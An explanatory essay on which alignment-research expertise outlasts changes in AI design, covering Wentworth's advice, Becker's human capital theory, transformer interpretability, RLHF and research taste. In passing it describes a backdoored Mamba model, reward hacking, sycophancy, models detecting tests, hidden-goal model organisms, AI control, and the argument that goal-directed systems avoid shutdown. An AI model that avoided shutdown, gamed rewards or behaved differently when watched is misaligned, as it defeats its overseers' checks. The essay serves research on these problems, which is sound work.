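# Which parts of alignment research expertise survive a change of AI paradigm?

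## What is the difference between expertise that lasts and expertise tied to current AI systems?

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and of detecting when they do not. Some of the expertise it requires is specific to the systems that companies build today, such as how a particular network design works inside, how developers tune a model after its main training run, and which software runs the experiments. The rest consists of abilities that ought to help with any AI system. Those usually proposed are research taste (judging which problems and experiments are worth the time before the results are in), security mindset (habitually asking how a system could fail or be made to fail), mathematical maturity (being able to read, build and check formal arguments in unfamiliar areas), experimental rigor (designing experiments so that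 the result can count against the hypothesis), and reasoning with threat models (step-by-step accounts of how harm could come about).

A transformer is the neural network design behind current large language models. Its central part, called attention, determines how much each word in a passage affects the interpretation of the others. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model toward outputs that people prefer. Interpretability is the study of how the inner workings of a trained network produce its behavior.

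### Two things that can change

A paradigm here means the shared way of building AI systems at a given time. Developers currently pretrain a large language model on an enormous amount of text, then tune it with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalizes others. A paradigm-general skill keeps most of its usefulness when the way of building AI changes. Paradigm-specific knowledge is useful only while developers build systems in a particular way.

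Philosophers of science use "paradigm" differently, to mean the assumptions and methods that a research community shares. Alignment research has its own paradigms in this sense. For example, interpretability researchers could replace one method of explaining networks with another, which would make some expertise obsolete even if the networks stayed the same.

When AI methods change, alignment research tends to change with them. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article on the news site Transformer, describes one such case. Researchers once had no clear idea how to teach an AI system human values. Then pretraining on human text became the dominant method, and models turned out to learn a good deal about values from that text, which in theory leaves less to instill by trial and error. The goal of alignment research stayed the same, but one of its hard problems changed because developers had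 found a better way to build AI, for reasons that had little to do with alignment.

The field's methods have also changed. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) reports that research based on or motivated by experiments has come to dominate, and that much of the experimental work uses large language models because they are the most generally capable systems available. It also suggests that knowledge of these models will stay useful for a while, because the AI agents now under development have a language model at their center and future robots may have something similar. Much of what the field now learns is therefore about one kind of system. Whether that is a problem depends on what else researchers learn in the process.

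### Wentworth's advice

Much of the discussion goes back to *Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth (2022) advises researchers to look for principles simple, fundamental and general enough to survive a change of foundations, even though nobody yet knows what the new foundations will be.

Wentworth's model is a theorem from physics. In 1918 Emmy Noether showed that every symmetry in the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity. For example, energy is conserved if the laws stay the same over time, and momentum is conserved if they stay the same when the whole universe moves to the left. Her proof covered only classical systems, whose differential equations come from minimizing a quantity called the action. Quantum mechanics replaced those foundations over the next few decades. The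 proof did not carry over, but the link between symmetry and conservation did, and Wentworth considers it arguably simpler and more elegant in the quantum version.

He tries to work the same way. He uses probability, information theory and causal models to study abstraction, which is roughly how one can throw away most of the information about a system and still answer questions about it accurately. He knows this framework is too narrow, since it takes logic for granted and so cannot account for mathematical abstractions such as addition, but he keeps it because he can prove things in it. One result, his Telephone Theorem, is that information sent over a long enough distance is either completely lost or almost perfectly preserved. He expects some version of that to remain true after "information" and "distance" are redefined.

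Wentworth argues against going straight for the next framework, because knowing where the present one fails leaves far too many possible replacements. Principles that already work narrow the search. He doubts that anyone would have found special relativity without electrodynamics and the Lorentz transformations (the equations relating measurements by observers in relative motion), and he describes Einstein's contribution as interpreting mathematics that mostly existed already.

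He also rejects the opposite approach of working within the current paradigm and ignoring the next. He grants that this suits people with short-term goals, but thinks they misjudge how short the term is. He spent about five years at startups that usually had about two years to show results and replaced most of their code within one. Knowledge about users, often from A/B tests, typically outlived the code, and occasionally a well-designed software library did too. He expected the next AI paradigm in less than five years.

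The first of two difficulties in using this as an account of expertise is the test. Wentworth suggests asking oneself whether a result will carry over and mostly trusting the answer, with simplicity and generality as the main signs. But his own post contains a counterexample. Physicists before Einstein took for granted Galilean relativity, under which velocities simply add up. It was simple and general, yet special relativity replaced it. It survives as an approximation at low speeds, which may be what more commonly happens to good principles. Noether's theorem is easy to recognize as a lasting result in hindsight.

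The other difficulty is that Wentworth writes about principles, which can survive in a textbook after the people who discovered them retire, whereas a skill belongs to a person. The link between symmetry and conservation survived the arrival of quantum mechanics, but that doesn't show whether a physicist trained in 1915 could do useful work in 1930. Wentworth mentions skills only in passing, when he allows that a team that moved from one kind of network to another presumably took some hard-to-describe skills along. The claim that skills last therefore needs separate evidence.

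### The economists' version

Economists had drawn a similar line between kinds of worker training sixty years earlier. Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, found that who pays for on-the-job training depends on where else the training is useful. General training raises a worker's productivity in many firms besides the one that provides it. For example, a machinist trained in the army can use the skill in steel and aircraft firms, and a doctor who interned at one hospital can work at others. Specific training raises productivity more in the firm that provides it than elsewhere, and completely specific training has no use anywhere else. Becker's examples of specific training include the training of astronauts and missile crews, whose skills had little civilian use, and the time a new employee spends getting to know the organization.

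He thought most training was a mixture, and proposed treating any piece of training as the sum of a completely general part and a completely specific part. The more the training raises wages at other firms, the larger the general part. This carries over well to alignment research. Somebody who spends a year on an interpretability project learns facts about one model and may also develop better judgment about experiments, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two they really learned.

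The analogy fails in one important respect, because a change of paradigm reaches every employer and researchers cannot avoid it by staying where they are. For Becker, specific training loses its value when the worker leaves the firm, so both sides have a reason to prevent the loss, and he predicts fewer quits and layoffs where training is more specific. Knowledge of transformers is quite general in Becker's sense, since nearly every AI company can use it, but it is still specific to the paradigm and may lose value when the paradigm changes.

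Later work in economics is more relevant here. *Human Capital Investment and Work Incentives* notes that human capital specific to an industry or occupation is more common than human capital specific to a single firm. A change in how AI is built resembles the decline of an industry's main technology more than the loss of a job.

Becker could also measure how general military skills were by looking at who left the military. Soldiers whose training had more civilian use re-enlisted less often, because civilian employers paid them more. Alignment researchers can't measure their skills this way, because no employer is hiring for the next paradigm yet. Any claim that a skill will last has to rest on indirect evidence, such as what happened to people who went through earlier changes or moved between fields.

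### Degrees of generality

Becker's mixture suggests that "general" and "specific" are the ends of a scale. For alignment research, it helps to mark four levels on that scale, based on how much current AI methods must remain in use for the knowledge to be useful.

The narrowest expertise is knowledge tied to one model family or one tool. *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All* (2026) tested AI agents on simulated household tasks, giving them written procedures in concise, moderate and detailed versions. Google's Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) did best with the concise version, while Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size did best with the moderate one. The largest Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, did best with the detailed version. Success also varied widely between types of task, so the exact rankings may not mean much. Still, someone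 who has learned by trial and error how much detail one model needs may have learned little that applies to other models.

A wider level of knowledge applies to transformer language models as a class. For example, knowing how attention moves information from one word's position to another helps with both Gemma and Qwen. Knowledge at this level is tied to the transformer and to language, but a model can have one without the other. Some image models are transformers, and some language models, such as those with the Mamba design, don't use attention. A researcher who is good at reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble depends more on language than on the transformer, because the model has to reason in words but can use any network to produce them.

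Other knowledge applies to any trained network. An example is knowing how to build a training environment with a deliberate loophole, reward a network for its score there, and check whether it learns to exploit the loophole and then misbehaves elsewhere. This procedure needs a system that learns from reward and a way to observe what the system does afterwards, but the system doesn't have to process text or use attention.

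The widest level covers any capable goal-directed system, trained or not. The standard example is the argument that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. This argument does not depend on the system being a neural network, but it does assume that the system pursues goals and can plan around obstacles. A future way of building AI might not meet even these conditions.

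How much a researcher stands to lose therefore depends on the size of the change. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a blog post about when human-level AI might arrive, distinguishes a shift as big as the invention of the large language model from one as big as deep learning, the method of training many-layered networks on data. After the smaller shift, knowledge of Gemma or of attention could lose most of its value while the loophole experiment stayed relevant. After the larger one, the loophole experiment might lose its relevance too, if the new systems did not learn from reward. The argument about switching off would still apply after either shift, provided the new systems still pursued goals. People who disagree about whether a skill is "paradigm-general" sometimes have different sizes of shift in mind.

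### Applying, being scarce, and being quick to relearn

Even once the size of the shift is settled, "this skill will last" can mean at least three things: that the skill still applies after the change; that it is still scarce, so a person who has it contributes something others cannot; or that the person would lose little, because whatever stops applying is quick to replace.

The expertise that lasts longest is often not the scarcest. Competent programming will probably be useful under any paradigm in which people run experiments on computers, but so many people can program that it hardly sets an alignment researcher apart. Just after a paradigm change, almost nobody understands the new systems, so knowledge of them is very scarce, even though it is highly specific to those systems. The few people who acquire it early may be more valuable than colleagues with broader abilities.

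How quickly expertise can be relearned matters just as much, though arguments about lasting skills often leave it out. Becker counts knowledge of one's organization as specific training, but few people consider it a great loss when they change jobs, because the next employer's orientation replaces most of it. If knowledge of transformers is like that, researchers will need a few months to adjust to a new paradigm, but if it takes years of practice to build up, they will need years. People who disagree over whether interpretability researcher Chris Olah's team had to start again from nothing when it turned from image networks to transformers are largely disagreeing about the speed of relearning.

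Becker's rule for when training pays can be adapted to show why a short life need not make knowledge a bad investment. Write C for the cost of learning something, b for the benefit it brings each year, i for the yearly discount rate and T for the number of years until a change of paradigm makes it useless. Learning it pays if

b/(1+i) + b/(1+i)² + … + b/(1+i)ᵀ ≥ C.

A paradigm change ends the benefits of expertise tied to current systems, which matters most when that expertise takes a long time to learn. For example, a skill might take two months to learn and save a researcher two months of work in each of the next three years, until a paradigm change makes it useless. Even at a discount rate of 10 percent, the skill saves the equivalent of about five months, so it was worth learning although it didn't last.

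Both the sum and Becker's division of training into two parts that are added together leave out the possibility that general ability lowers C. A researcher with good judgment about experiments could learn the facts about a new kind of system faster than one without it. Part of the value of general skill would then be that it makes specific skill easier to replace.

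## What knowledge is tied to today's language models, and how tightly?

Researchers who work with large language models learn how transformers compute their outputs, how developers tune models with human feedback, and how to use the software that runs experiments. Each subject includes knowledge at several of the four levels of generality, from facts about a single model or tool to lessons that hold for any capable goal-directed system.

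### How a transformer works inside

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and every layer then adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and treats it as a channel through which the layers pass information to each other, because it does no processing of its own. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for each possible next token.

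The layers alternate between two types. MLP layers work on each token's vector separately, while attention layers move information between positions in the text. An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. Elhage and colleagues showed that one can split each head into two independent parts, one that determines which positions the head reads from and another that determines what it copies from them. If x holds the vectors for all positions, the head's output is

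h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) · x, where A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x).

A contains the weight that each position gives to earlier positions. The product W_O W_V maps the vector at one position to what the head writes at other positions. Training sets all the W matrices.

This way of writing attention helped the team explain what it called induction heads. Suppose a story mentions the name Dursley, which the model reads as several tokens. When the first of those tokens appears again, an induction head attends mostly to the token that followed it last time and raises the probability that the same token comes next. This takes two layers. A head in the first layer writes information about the previous token into each position, and the induction head in the second layer uses it to find the position whose previous token matches the current one. The team tested the explanation on a repeated sequence of random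 tokens, where knowledge of English doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right tokens.

The numbers in a particular model's matrices are useful to hardly anyone except people studying that model. Splitting an attention head into two parts works for every transformer, but not for a network without attention. The residual stream is more general because layers in earlier image networks also added to a running total, although Elhage and colleagues point out that the transformer's purely linear version is very unusual. The rule an induction head follows (find the last time this happened and predict the same continuation) may be the most general part, because a network could follow it by other means.

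One can check this sorting on language models that don't use attention to look back at earlier tokens. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three transformer interpretability methods on two such models, Mamba and RWKV, which carry a compressed state of fixed size from token to token.

The first method was steering, in which a researcher averages a model's internal activity over examples that show some behavior, subtracts the average over examples that don't, and adds the difference to the residual stream while the model runs. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, this changed the probability of a behavior by at most 0.15. In a transformer of similar size trained on the same dataset, the largest change was 0.2. Steering had almost no effect on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in either model. Paulo and colleagues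 had expected the compressed state to make models like Mamba easier to steer, but for many behaviors the effect was smaller than in the transformer. They also found a new way to steer, by adding a vector to the compressed state itself, but the combined effect of the two methods was less than the sum of their separate effects.

The second method, the tuned lens, translates the residual stream at each layer into a prediction of the next token, which shows how the prediction improves from layer to layer. It worked on both new architectures, Mamba and RWKV. According to Paulo and colleagues, the method needs only layers that normalize their input and then add to a running total, which both architectures have. In Mamba's early layers, however, the lens returned the input, because Mamba uses the same matrix to encode and decode tokens.

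To test the third method, the researchers trained Mamba to give wrong answers whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. They then fitted a linear classifier to the model's internal activity, using only prompts with the name Alice, where the model answered correctly. The classifier could still pick out the right answers in Bob's prompts, including on harder questions than those it was trained on.

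So these "transformer methods" don't require a transformer. A researcher could have predicted that the tuned lens would carry over by understanding why it works, but not by knowing only how to run it. This was a mild test, though, because Mamba and RWKV are still language models pretrained on text. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that adjusting selected parts of Mamba's internal activity improved its performance, but leaves open whether the same procedure would work on other architectures.

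### The craft of sparse autoencoders

A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons, which researchers call superposition. Single neurons are then hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to undo this. It rewrites each vector x of internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one understandable feature. In the basic version, training minimizes

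‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|,

where x̂ is the reconstruction, fᵢ is the strength of the i-th feature, and λ sets how strongly the penalty pushes features toward zero.

Much of the skill in using sparse autoencoders lies in handling their side effects. The sparsity penalty also lowers the strength of features that are present, which is called shrinkage. A variant called JumpReLU reduces shrinkage by setting weak features to zero and leaving strong ones unchanged. Another side effect is absorption, in which a feature for "starts with S" may fail to activate on the word "short" because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead. Matryoshka autoencoders counter this by training nested dictionaries, the smallest of which has to reconstruct the vector without the specific features.

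A dictionary trained on one layer of one model is very narrow knowledge. Knowing how to spot shrinkage and absorption in sparse autoencoders is much more general, because it could help with any network whose activity can be recorded as vectors. But it could still lose its value first if a better method replaces sparse autoencoders. The broader idea, that a network uses only a few of its many features at a time and that one should look for those, doesn't depend on how one finds them.

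### Did Chris Olah's team start again from zero?

Wentworth cited the move of Chris Olah's team to transformers in 2021 as a warning. As far as he could tell, the team had restarted from roughly zero, apart from hard-to-describe skills, and he expected the same to happen at the next shift. A commenter on his post thought this was a bad example because the team had made a lot of progress on transformers fairly quickly. The commenter took this as a sign that skills and principles had carried over, such as the idea of circuits and the idea that similar circuits form in different networks.

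In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They proposed that networks consist of understandable features, such as detectors for curves or dog heads, and that the connections between features form circuits, from which one can read an algorithm. They also proposed that analogous features and circuits form across models, which they called universality. They gave seven kinds of evidence that certain neurons detect curves. For example, they tested the neurons on synthetic images of curves, and they rebuilt the detector by setting all its weights by hand. They noted that none of the seven kinds of evidence was specific to curves.

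Much of this was no use for transformers. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the circuits approach "needs to be significantly rethought" for language models, because attention heads are quite different from anything in the image networks. Rotating the coordinates of the residual stream, along with the matrices that read and write it, also leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Individual coordinates therefore have no special meaning, which rules out some of the old ways of studying a network. Some shortcuts had also depended on properties of images that words lack, such as rotational symmetry. In a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that symmetry had made the curve circuits about 50 times simpler to understand, because the network contains the same detector at many rotations.

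The aim and the standard of evidence carried over. In the 2021 paper, the team again tried to read algorithms from a network's weights, and the test on random repeated tokens served the same purpose as the synthetic curves. The team also saw heads in large models that resembled those in its small ones, a modest case of universality. Olah told 80,000 Hours that the core of the approach was paying attention to features and how they connect. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, he still used image networks to introduce the field, in terms of features, weights and circuits.

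The method developed for image networks had least success in the transformer's MLP layers, even though it applied most directly there. The plan was to find out what the neurons represent, how the network computes them and what it uses them for. That requires neurons that can be interpreted individually, and the team found few. This left a large gap, since MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The progress came with attention, which needed new mathematics. Olah and colleagues had already found a neuron that was hard to interpret in 2020, in an image network, where it responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They suggested superposition as the cause. This account of where their method failed was one of the most useful results of the image work, and it guided much of the later work on language models, including sparse autoencoders.

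Olah is the only author the 2020 and 2021 papers share, although Wentworth and the commenter both speak of a team. The 2021 paper's statement of contributions credits him with the foundational ideas of the transformer framework and the discovery of induction heads, which fits the view that his experience carried over. It also credits large parts of the work to Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson and Neel Nanda, who did not co-write *Zoom In*. The group needed about a year to produce a first account of very small models, with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers. Nobody knows how long an equally able group without Olah would have taken, so the case can't show how much his earlier experience helped. "Roughly zero" is a fair description of how much factual knowledge carried over, but it leaves out the team's research question, its standard of proof and the idea of superposition.

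### Training with human feedback, step by step

RLHF practitioners' knowledge is mostly about how to get a delicate training process to work. The process usually starts from a pretrained model that developers have already tuned on examples of good answers.

Developers first collect preference data by having the model answer the same prompt two or more times and asking a person to mark the best answer. The recipe covers which prompts to use, how to word the instructions and how to catch careless raters. The lesson is that people reward what they can see, so they may prefer a confident answer to a correct one, or an answer that agrees with them. The data will contain that preference whatever kind of system produced the answers. Someone who has spent months reading disputed ratings has learned something that applies to any system trained on human judgment, even one without a neural network.

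The next step is to train a reward model, which predicts these choices by giving each answer a score r. The usual assumption is that the probability of a person preferring answer a to answer b is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

A two-point difference in score means about 88 percent of raters should prefer the higher-scoring answer. To build the reward model, developers typically take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. That method is for transformers, but the more general lesson is that a model trained to score answers is reliable only for answers similar to those in its training data. Any trained network has this weakness, and it matters here because the last step of training pushes the language model toward answers that nobody has rated.

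In that last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the model π to score well without drifting too far from the starting model π₀. For prompts x and answers y, it maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second is a penalty, in which KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how much that movement costs. The best possible solution has a simple form:

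π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one.

An example shows why β matters. Suppose the starting model gives a correct answer 90 percent of the time and a flattering wrong one 10 percent of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores the flattering answer two points higher. The trained model then flatters 23 percent of the time with β = 2, 45 percent with β = 1, and 86 percent with β = 0.5. The reward model's mistake is the same in all three cases, but a weaker penalty lets it affect the trained model more.

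The best-known lesson of RLHF is that when training optimizes hard for the score from a reward model, which only approximates what people want, the score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers first improves and then gets worse. This happens because more and more of the top-scoring answers score well because of errors in the reward model. The lesson belongs at the most general level, since it applies to anything that optimizes an imperfect measure, including schools that teach to a test.

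Practitioners also know things that are much less general, such as good values of β, how to stop the commonly used algorithm PPO from becoming unstable, and how to fit several large networks into memory at once. Some of this lost value without any change of paradigm. If one solves the equation for π* for the score, one gets

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it drops out of the difference r(a) − r(b). Developers can therefore train the model directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, a method called direct preference optimization. Where developers adopted it, skill with PPO mattered less, but the objective and the need for good preference data stayed the same. Developers also now train models heavily on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and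 coding. The program replaces the human rater for those tasks, but it is still an imperfect measure that the model can exploit.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model is useful only if that model is worth staying close to. Today's developers have such a model because they pretrain on human text first. If a future system learned to pursue goals before it had learned much about the world, staying close to its starting point would offer no protection. A researcher would still know that the score is only a stand-in for the intended goal, but would have lost the usual way of limiting the damage from optimizing it.

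### What users learn from the tools

Software commands are the part of a researcher's knowledge that goes out of date fastest. Other knowledge of the tools may last longer, depending on what each tool requires of the system under study and what people learn by using it.

TransformerLens is a library that lets users record the activity at any point inside an open language model, change it, and see what happens to the output. The names of its functions and of the parts it exposes are specific to the library and to transformers. Its users mainly practice a form of experiment in which they run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy a piece of internal activity from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, that piece helps to cause the answer. This method works on any network whose activity researchers can read and overwrite.

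The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, makes Inspect, a framework for building evaluations. A user supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them, and a scorer. Inspect requires very little of the model beyond the ability to attempt the tasks. People who use it for long learn to read the transcripts before trusting the score, because a scorer may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format or accept a wrong one that contains the right word. This lesson applies to any system that can be tested.

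Petri, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, automates part of an audit. One language model plays users and simulates tools in long conversations with the model under test, and another grades the transcripts. Petri requires a system that can converse, or an adapter that translates between text and whatever the system uses. Researchers who use Petri practice making scenarios believable and distinguishing a model that behaves well from one that has detected the test. These skills would help with any system that can tell a test from real use.

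A mistake in the work on transformer circuits shows how much researchers depend on knowledge that isn't specific to their tools. Elhage and colleagues published a diagram that showed less interaction between attention heads than there was, and later corrected it. The error came from a library the team had written to speed up matrix calculations, which changed the order of the matrices in a product. Reordering them doesn't affect the trace of the product (the sum of its diagonal entries), since Tr(AB) = Tr(BA), but it can change the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all the squared entries), which the team was computing. Knowledge of linear algebra would have revealed the error, while practice with the library would not, and that knowledge will still be correct after the library is forgotten.

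### If the first dangerous AI is not a language model

In a 2026 post, someone planning to do alignment research on language models asked whether that research would still help if the first AI capable of taking over were something else. The author defined a language model as any system that developers pretrain on large amounts of data and then tune by the standard method of making small, successive adjustments to its parameters. The alternatives include systems that gain most of their abilities by updating a memory bank, hybrids that rely on symbolic reasoning, and groups of AI systems that are far more capable together than any one member. The author assumed that the new systems would be at least as powerful as current ones, though not wildly superhuman, and that developers could train them to do specific things.

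On these assumptions, the author was surprised by how much carries over. Behavioral evaluations don't require access to a system's internals, so researchers could run them on the new systems, and the author claims that even the infrastructure would work without modification. That seems too strong for a tool such as Petri if the new system doesn't communicate in text. Researchers could also repeat most work on model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a flaw so they can study it. For example, they could give a new kind of system a hidden goal and see whether a second team can find it.

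Sparse decomposition should also carry over, for reasons unrelated to transformers. A general system doesn't need all its knowledge for any one task, so most of its parts should be inactive at any moment, and a few active parts are easier to follow than thousands. Different systems may also learn similar representations of the same world, which would let researchers translate a new system's concepts into those of a language model they already understand. That similarity is a hypothesis, and the case is weaker without it. The author is less sure that steering will transfer and knows of no principled reason to expect it.

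Work on chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, is the clearest case of research that would not carry over, because it needs a system that reasons in words. Some of its techniques might have counterparts in other systems, such as restarting a system many times from the middle of a task to see which steps affect the outcome.

One reader replied that much alignment work requires only a system that learns, and that a lot of work on AI control (keeping an AI from doing harm even if it is trying to) requires only a program running on a computer. Another expected a period of hybrids, in which developers add new types of layer to existing models and gradually drop the old ones, so it may become unclear whether a model is still a transformer. Language models might also help to build and monitor their successors. In either case, knowledge of language models would lose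 its value gradually, and researchers would have time to learn about the new systems.

The post's main counterpoint is that other systems may generalize differently, so the same training could lead to different behavior in new situations. A questionnaire that reliably detects sycophancy in language models might predict nothing about a new system. Flaws that researchers deliberately train into the new system might look nothing like those that arise by accident. This affects researchers even more than their methods, because much of what an experienced researcher knows is what to expect when language models are trained. For example, a researcher may have learned that a model trained on documents about reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a loophole) may start to do it. Such expectations let researchers choose good experiments and notice odd results. If new systems generalize differently,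 a researcher could repeat every procedure correctly and still misread the results.

The post also claims, in a single sentence, that work on language models could make researchers better at alignment research in general. Its discussion of experiments implies a stronger version of this claim. According to the post, the most valuable papers address good questions, and once researchers know which experiments are worth running, AI coding assistants can rerun them on a new kind of system. On this view, the lasting part of a researcher's expertise is knowing which questions to ask. The post gives no evidence that working on language models teaches this skill, or that people who have it for language models could apply it to other systems.

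## Does research taste carry over, and how good is it when tested?

If the lasting part of a researcher's expertise is knowing which questions to ask, much depends on what researchers call taste. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Chris Olah defined it roughly as the ability to choose good problems. In a 2025 guide for newcomers, an experienced interpretability researcher defined it more broadly as the judgment behind every project decision that has no obvious right answer. These decisions include choosing the problem, judging whether an odd result is a discovery or a fault in the setup, finding an experiment that would distinguish between two explanations, deciding when to give up on an approach, and selecting which findings belong in the paper.

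Taste in Olah's sense is more likely to outlast today's systems. Someone can judge, without referring to transformers, that it matters whether an AI system behaves the same when it believes nobody is watching. The wider definition also covers deciding whether a strange feature in a sparse autoencoder is real or a result of absorption, which requires knowing about absorption. The interpretability researcher prefers the wide definition because good judgment seems to be a fairly general skill, so getting better at one part often helps with the rest. But the researcher's explanation is that all the parts draw on the same concepts and knowledge of the field, which would make taste general across tasks within a field and, if anything, less general across fields.

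The guide's list of what goes into taste supports this. Besides gut feeling, it includes an explicit understanding of the field, which for interpretability means the residual stream, superposition, the standard techniques and when to use them, and some linear algebra. Apart from the linear algebra, much of this is the knowledge of current systems that taste is supposed to outlast. A sense of what the field needs, such as which work would make advanced AI safer, should hold up better. The last item is conviction, which helps people persist through failed experiments. People tend to acquire it long before their intuitions are reliable enough to justify it, and a change of paradigm would not in itself remove it, even if their intuitions stopped working.

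### How researchers learn taste

According to both accounts, taste is hard to acquire because finding out whether a research idea was any good often takes months of work, so a researcher gets only a few results a year to learn from. The interpretability researcher compares a newcomer's intuition to an untrained neural network, which starts out poor and improves only with many varied examples. Small decisions supply those examples much faster, since a researcher may learn within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed.

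This difference affects how long each kind of judgment takes to relearn. Suppose a researcher loses both in a paradigm change and, to pick a number, needs feedback on 50 decisions of each kind before their judgment becomes useful again. Relearning to design experiments would take about five months at one experiment every two working days. Relearning to choose projects would take more than twelve years at four projects a year, and the researcher might still be choosing badly when the next paradigm change arrives.

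Most advice on developing taste is therefore about getting more feedback, even if it is worse. Olah suggests that a researcher list ideas and have a respected mentor rate each one from 1 to 10, and also pay attention when other people try an idea the researcher has had. The guide for newcomers recommends predicting a mentor's answer before asking and, if the prediction was wrong, working out why. Another writer, who interviewed several researchers about their skills, estimated that feedback from a mentor is about 7,000 times as fast as feedback from large experiments, because a large experiment might take a month while a mentor can comment on ten ideas in an hour.

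These shortcuts also fit a person's taste to the field in which they developed it. Newcomers who learn from a mentor's ratings learn to predict the mentor, who learned from projects on current systems. Like a reward model, these newcomers may misjudge projects unlike their examples. Learning from papers adds another bias, because researchers publish few of their failures. Mentors' ratings are probably least reliable just after a paradigm change, when people need them most.

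Some researchers distrust mentors' ratings even when the paradigm isn't changing. Christian Szegedy, an AI researcher whose comment Olah reproduces, attributed most of his errors to listening to criticism from mentors he respected. Olah thought there was a lot of truth in this but warned about survivorship bias, because we hear less from people who ignored their mentors and failed.

The interpretability researcher warns in the guide that taste from other fields often translates poorly and can bring counterproductive habits. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but a mentor has reason to notice such problems.

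### The case that taste belongs to one field

A 2025 essay on exploration (doing things to find out how the world works) gives a fuller argument for this view. Its writer says research progress depends on how many experiments people run, how much they learn from each, and how well they choose them. Choosing well takes general reasoning as well as taste, which here means a learned feel for how much useful information an experiment will yield.

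A small calculation shows why general reasoning isn't enough. Suppose a project is worth 10 if a new method works and 0 if it doesn't, while a safe alternative is worth 4. Let p be the probability that the method works. A quick pilot study that settles the question is then worth

10p + 4(1 − p) − max(10p, 4),

which is the expected value of choosing after the pilot minus the expected value of choosing now. With p = 0.4, the pilot is worth 2.4, or more than half as much as the safe project. With p = 0.05 it is worth only 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and with p = 0.95 only 0.2. The formula is the same for every kind of AI system, but the value of p has to come from somewhere, usually from having seen similar methods succeed and fail. Someone who learned on transformers to expect p = 0.4 could waste a lot of time on pilots for a new kind of system where the true value is 0.05.

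The essay points out that people have no instinct for which experiments would reveal the most about a new material or an unfamiliar mathematical object. Experts do contribute to other fields, but almost always after learning them in some depth. Playfulness, open-mindedness and the habit of planning for new and interesting results do transfer, but these are a smaller part of the skill, and knowing what would be new or interesting in a field takes experience in it.

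The writer also describes taste as a kind of capital that depreciates. Intuitions go out of date as the open questions in a field change, and people age or get distracted. This happens slowly in steady fields and can be very rapid in AI, with or without a change of paradigm. Nobody seems to have measured the rate, but it is easy to see what a high rate would imply. If a researcher gains one unit of taste a year and loses a fraction δ of the total each year, then after n years the total is

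(1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ) / δ.

If researchers lose 10 percent of their taste each year, one with ten years' experience has 3.4 times as much taste as one with two. If they lose 50 percent a year, the more experienced researcher has only 1.3 times as much.

That second figure is hard to reconcile with what researchers report. The writer who interviewed them concluded that taste seems to explain more of the gap between junior and senior researchers than anything else. A handful of conversations can't establish this, but if it is roughly true in AI, either taste loses value more slowly than the essay implies, or senior researchers are unusually fast at replacing what they lose.

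### What might last anyway

The best reply from people who believe that taste lasts is to point to that speed of replacement. The essay's writer grants that some people pick up taste in a new field better than others, because they are keener to explore, learn more from each result or plan their next steps better, but thinks this only makes taste look general. That distinction hardly matters to someone facing a new paradigm, though, because a researcher who needs one year instead of three to learn which experiments are worth running will do better either way.

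Olah's advice also assumes that something carries over. He recommends reading about the history of science and asking why some researchers worked on important directions that their contemporaries ignored, which would make little sense for an AI researcher if taste applied only within one field. Several of the questions he collected from colleagues would work in any subject, such as whether one would be excited to read a paper if another group had published it, and whether a problem contains the main obstacle even if solving it won't sound impressive.

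Olah also has advice for researchers who have become attached to one direction. Every year or two, they should spend a week or two listing the most promising alternatives, then ask what they would choose if they were starting from scratch. A paradigm change is an especially good time to do this. But Olah also says that nobody has taste "in a vacuum", without theoretical knowledge and close contact with the problems, so a researcher who brings these questions to a new field may still be unable to answer them.

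Some researchers also use their taste from the start to look for ideas that will outlast the current paradigm, as Wentworth does in *Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm*. The forum post *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* recounts a conversation in which he said that natural abstraction, his own line of research, was not a good paradigm for alignment. He thought it would likely produce a paradigm closer to the right one, which he guessed was maybe three paradigms away.

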